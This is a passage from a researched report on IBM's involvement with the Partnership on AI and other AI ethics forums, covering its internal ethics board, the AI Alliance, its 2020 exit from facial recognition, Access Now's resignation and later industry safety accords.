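
### IBM in PAI's later projects

The record of IBM's part in later projects is less complete. The Partnership on AI published a framework and case studies on collaboration between people and AI in 2019, and guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models in 2023. Its timeline lists both without naming contributors, so it does not show whether IBM's staff took part.

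Organisations that support PAI's framework on synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered with AI) sign up and report on how they apply it, which is a firmer commitment than letting an employee join a working group. The framework had ten supporters at its launch in 2023, and PAI later analysed case studies from 18. Across its timeline and 2025 annual report, PAI names nine organisations that submitted case studies: Adobe, the BBC, Code for Africa, Google, Meedan, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. IBM is not among them, but neither document gives the full list.

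In its 2025 report, PAI announced an Enterprise AI Steering Committee, which would suit IBM better. The committee guides the responsible use of AI by businesses and other organisations, the customers IBM had in mind when it helped found PAI. PAI quotes Paula Goldman of Salesforce on "our collaboration" within the committee but does not list the members, so it is unclear whether IBM has anyone on it.

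## The partnership among IBM's other AI ethics commitments

PAI's guidance changes what IBM does only if people inside the company adopt it. IBM has its own principles and an internal ethics board for making such decisions. It has also joined several other organizations that publish advice on the same subjects.

### How outside advice could reach IBM's decisions

When Rossi arrived at IBM in 2015, she gathered 40 colleagues to discuss AI ethics. In *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, Green and Lim (2021) credit this group with the September 2016 paper on trust that Banavar wrote up for IBM, which they say committed the company to creating an internal ethics board. IBM therefore decided on the board before PAI had produced anything that could have prompted it. The board received its mandate in 2019, a year after IBM announced its Principles for Trust and Transparency.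 Under the current wording of those principles, technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent.

IBM (2024) explained the board's procedure in a five-year review. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who are the first to review any proposed use of AI. They ask what data it relies on, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. They deal with some risks themselves and send other projects to the board. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders sits above the board and, according to IBM, also helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance.

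Rossi co-chaired the ethics board while she held IBM's seat at PAI, so she could have raised PAI's findings with the board. If a PAI study had found that companies were releasing hiring software without asking how it affected rejected applicants, for example, the board could have told the focal points to ask about those applicants in every review. The board's members in 2024 also included Roslyn Docktor, whom PAI later named as Rossi's successor, and Kush Varshney, who had been thanked in two PAI papers.

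PAI's tenets could also influence IBM through the "AI Baseline", a list of principles that recur in regulations and voluntary commitments. The board contributes to this list, but IBM's review does not give its sources. The review mentions PAI only as an entry in the company's history, and IBM does not credit it with any decision. IBM also does not name any project that the board turned down, so it is hard to tell how much the board changes.

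IBM had a reason to want outside advice. *Advancing AI ethics beyond compliance*, by Goehring, Rossi and Zaharchuk, reported on an IBM survey from late 2018 in which 1,250 executives weighed six ethical concerns against one another. Data responsibility came first with a weight of 0.29, while shared prosperity and the effect on jobs came last with 0.12 each. The paper called this inward focus short-sighted and concluded that no organisation could resolve the ethical problems of AI alone. PAI had a working group on labour and later started a project on shared prosperity, so it could press IBM on the concerns that business executives, the people who buy from IBM, ranked lowest.

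### What the other forums produce

Green and Lim say IBM spends time and money on outside bodies to teach people about AI, to hear how AI is affecting them, and to steer the technology towards good uses. Of these, only hearing how AI affects people would be likely to change IBM's own conduct. Green and Lim are sympathetic sources, since Lim was a fellow at the World Economic Forum, one of the bodies IBM works with, and their article belongs to a series on companies with good practice to share.

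| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | What it asks of IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | Companies, academics, civil society | Research, guidance and frameworks | A yearly contribution and an effort to uphold the tenets |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | Experts chosen by the European Commission | Ethics guidelines and policy advice | Nothing directly |
| Rome Call for AI Ethics | The Vatican, companies, public bodies | A short statement of principles | A public promise, with no penalty for breaking it |
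| World Economic Forum's AI groups | Executives, a union leader, international bodies | Case studies and joint projects | Participation |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Governments, with expert advisers | Principles and reports for governments | Nothing directly |
| AI Alliance | Companies, universities, research agencies, nonprofits | Open-source tools, models, tests and advocacy | Work on shared projects, and fees in its trade association |

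None of these bodies can force IBM to do anything. IBM was a founding member of the Rome Call in 2020 and classes it as "voluntary but non-binding", along with the European Commission's AI Pact and the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

The EU's expert group came closest to producing law. Rossi and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now were both members. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019, were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which refers to them, is binding on IBM when it sells AI in Europe. Rossi was already telling companies to prepare for the Act in 2021, when it was still a proposal. In Baram (2021), *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, she added that a company should avoid even a legal use of AI if it would damage clients' trust.

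The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. A group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI the following year, and it has since merged its work with the OECD's. Both address governments, so their advice affects IBM only when a government acts on it.

The World Economic Forum had access to more senior people at IBM than PAI did. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, sat on the steering committee of the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance with Sharan Burrow, then head of the International Trade Union Confederation, according to ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance*. IBM's director at PAI, Rossi, was a researcher. Krishna could presumably have acted on what he heard more quickly than Rossi could, but neither ETCentric's report nor Green and Lim's article shows that he did.

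The best example of IBM adopting a forum's work comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a body smaller than PAI that IBM helped found in 2020. IBM reports that it led the testing and adoption of the alliance's Data Provenance Standards in 2024. IBM makes no similar claim about any PAI document in either of its retrospectives on the ethics board.

### The AI Alliance

IBM took a much larger role in the AI Alliance, which it launched with Meta and more than 50 other organisations in December 2023. Members work on open AI, meaning models, data and software that others can inspect and reuse. The alliance planned to build safety tests, support open models in many languages, improve software for AI chips, train students and advise policymakers.

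PAI was itself a founding member of the Alliance. Finlay said on its behalf at the launch that open science should contribute to safe and responsible AI. Of the six companies that founded PAI, only IBM and Meta were on the Alliance's launch list. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented the Alliance as a challenge to the dominant AI companies, several of which sat on PAI's board with IBM.

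The AI Alliance aims, among other things, to inform policymakers about "precision regulation", IBM's name for its policy of regulating risky uses of AI rather than the technology in general. In June 2025 the Alliance, by then more than 180 organisations, split into two nonprofits, a charity for research and education and a trade association for technology and advocacy (AI Alliance, 2025). Anthony Annunziata of IBM became founding co-chair of both, alongside a representative of Meta. By contrast, IBM had one of eighteen votes at PAI, which had said it did not intend to lobby.

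IBM's influence over the charity may have weakened since. By November 2026 the Alliance had more than 200 members, and its *Leadership* page listed no IBM employee on the charity's board. The page listed Yann LeCun, who had represented Facebook at PAI's launch, as chief science adviser. The Alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research in Zurich.

The Alliance argues for IBM's preferred policy and builds software IBM can use, which PAI could not do. It is less suited to telling IBM what it does not want to hear. PAI's partners include campaigners who oppose some of the products technology companies sell, such as facial recognition software. IBM stopped selling its general-purpose version of that software in 2020.

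### Facial recognition as a test case

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, Krishna wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. The commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Krishna announced that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" software for recognising or analysing faces, and that it opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

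He proposed a national dialogue on whether and how police should use facial recognition, but did not ask for a ban. He wanted sellers and users of AI to test it for bias and have the tests audited. He also recommended more body cameras and data analytics in policing.

IBM told Quartz that it had stopped researching, developing, marketing and selling the technology, and did not use it itself. The words "general purpose" allowed some exceptions, however. According to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), a republished Washington Post report, IBM would keep face scans for unlocking devices, and software that recognises objects such as crops or abandoned suitcases. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would continue to support existing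 customers, and IBM told Quartz it had been winding down their use for months.

Quartz traces the decision in part to Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces. IBM's product had the widest gap, with accuracy 34.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. By January 2019, when Buolamwini and Inioluwa Raji published a follow-up, IBM and the other companies had made changes to reduce the bias.

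That same month, IBM also tried to fix the data by releasing Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million images meant to represent more kinds of people. In March, NBC revealed that IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. IBM removed its face-detection tool from its public API in September 2019, nine months before Krishna's letter.

An unnamed person familiar with the decision told the Post that it followed more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates. The decision cost IBM fairly little money. A Morningstar analyst told the same newspaper that facial recognition was a very small part of IBM's business, and Consumer Reports noted that IBM trailed its competitors and that some people saw the withdrawal as public relations. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*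 (Meyer, 2020) called it the boldest step yet by a large technology company against discriminatory use of the technology. Within three days, Amazon had suspended police use of its own software for a year, and Microsoft had stopped sales to police until there were federal rules. The protests were putting pressure on all three companies, so IBM's example can't fully explain what the other two did.

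Krishna did not mention PAI in the letter, and neither Quartz nor the Post connects PAI with the decision. IBM could not have been following a PAI recommendation because, according to VentureBeat (2020), PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

PAI may have influenced IBM indirectly. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all PAI members that led or supported bans on facial recognition, and IBM's staff may well have heard their arguments at PAI meetings. But these groups were making the same arguments in legislatures and in public, so IBM would have heard them anyway. Raji is another link because she co-wrote PAI's 2019 paper on ABOUT ML, though Quartz does not connect her research on faces with PAI.

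IBM's use of the Flickr photographs suggests that the tenets had little effect by themselves. IBM committed in 2016 to working to protect people's privacy, but less than three years later it was distributing pictures of people without their consent. The public criticism after NBC's report appears to have had more effect than the tenet.

### Access Now's resignation

Four months after Krishna's letter, Access Now resigned from PAI, which it had joined about a year earlier. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society groups systematically.

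Access Now also disagreed with PAI about method. It wanted human rights impact assessments, firm limits on certain uses of AI, and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. PAI's members disagreed too much for its publications to go that far. This part of the dispute was predictable, because Access Now had said when it joined that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

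Lyons replied for PAI in an interview with VentureBeat. She said that changing an industry takes time, that PAI had only been running programmes for two years, and that consensus among such different members cannot be rushed. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's part in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw. She also said PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how some companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies.

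On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decided case by case where taking a position would have the most effect. It had already taken one against using algorithms to assess risk before criminal trials. Amazon and Microsoft, both founding companies, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. This may have made agreement harder, though Lyons did not give it as a reason.

The complaint partly fits IBM. Access Now wrote of "member companies" and did not single IBM out. IBM had already gone further on facial recognition than Amazon or Microsoft, whose measures were temporary and covered only the police. But Access Now's main criticism was that PAI did not change companies, and IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition does not rebut this, because the pressure people described at the time came from outside PAI. IBM may be among the companies Lyons would not name, but an anonymous example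 is weak evidence.

The charge about consultation is harder to judge, because IBM could have consulted civil society groups informally, through PAI or directly. In its 2024 review, IBM describes employees taking part in every stage of a product's assessment but mentions no regular stage at which these groups comment.

The two organisations also disagree about regulation. In its letter, Access Now explicitly rejected the "risk-based" approach that IBM has long supported.

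### IBM's position in 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 review, IBM favoured regulating the risks of AI rather than algorithms, holding both creators and deployers accountable rather than giving them immunity, and supporting open innovation rather than requiring licences to develop AI. Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy and trust officer, had argued for precision regulation before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. IBM also supports the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act. The company's 2026 page on responsible technology still includes openness among its principles and lists PAI as one of four partnerships, alongside the AI Alliance, the Data & Trust Alliance (under a slightly different name) and a technology ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame. Rossi still co-chairs the internal board, now with Betsy Greytok.

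Much of the newer activity concerns the companies that build the most advanced models. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports on a plan that began with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The standards body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees brokers in the United States. That authority can fine or expel its members, so a close copy would have powers that PAI's founders expressly disclaimed in 2016. OpenAI named Anthropic and Google as collaborators, and AFP's summary of the plan does not mention IBM.

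Two weeks later, six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. IBM was not one of them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the terms.

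IBM's absence probably reflects what it makes. Its Granite models are open and meant for businesses, and IBM does not compete to build the most capable systems. It has, however, joined other arrangements for model developers. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. IBM has therefore accepted at least one set of detailed commitments that PAI helped to draft, though many other organisations contributed and IBM had commercial reasons to sign.

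The White House was considering whether to give its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. If it does, and if the rules extend beyond the most advanced models, IBM could face audit requirements based on an agreement it did not sign.
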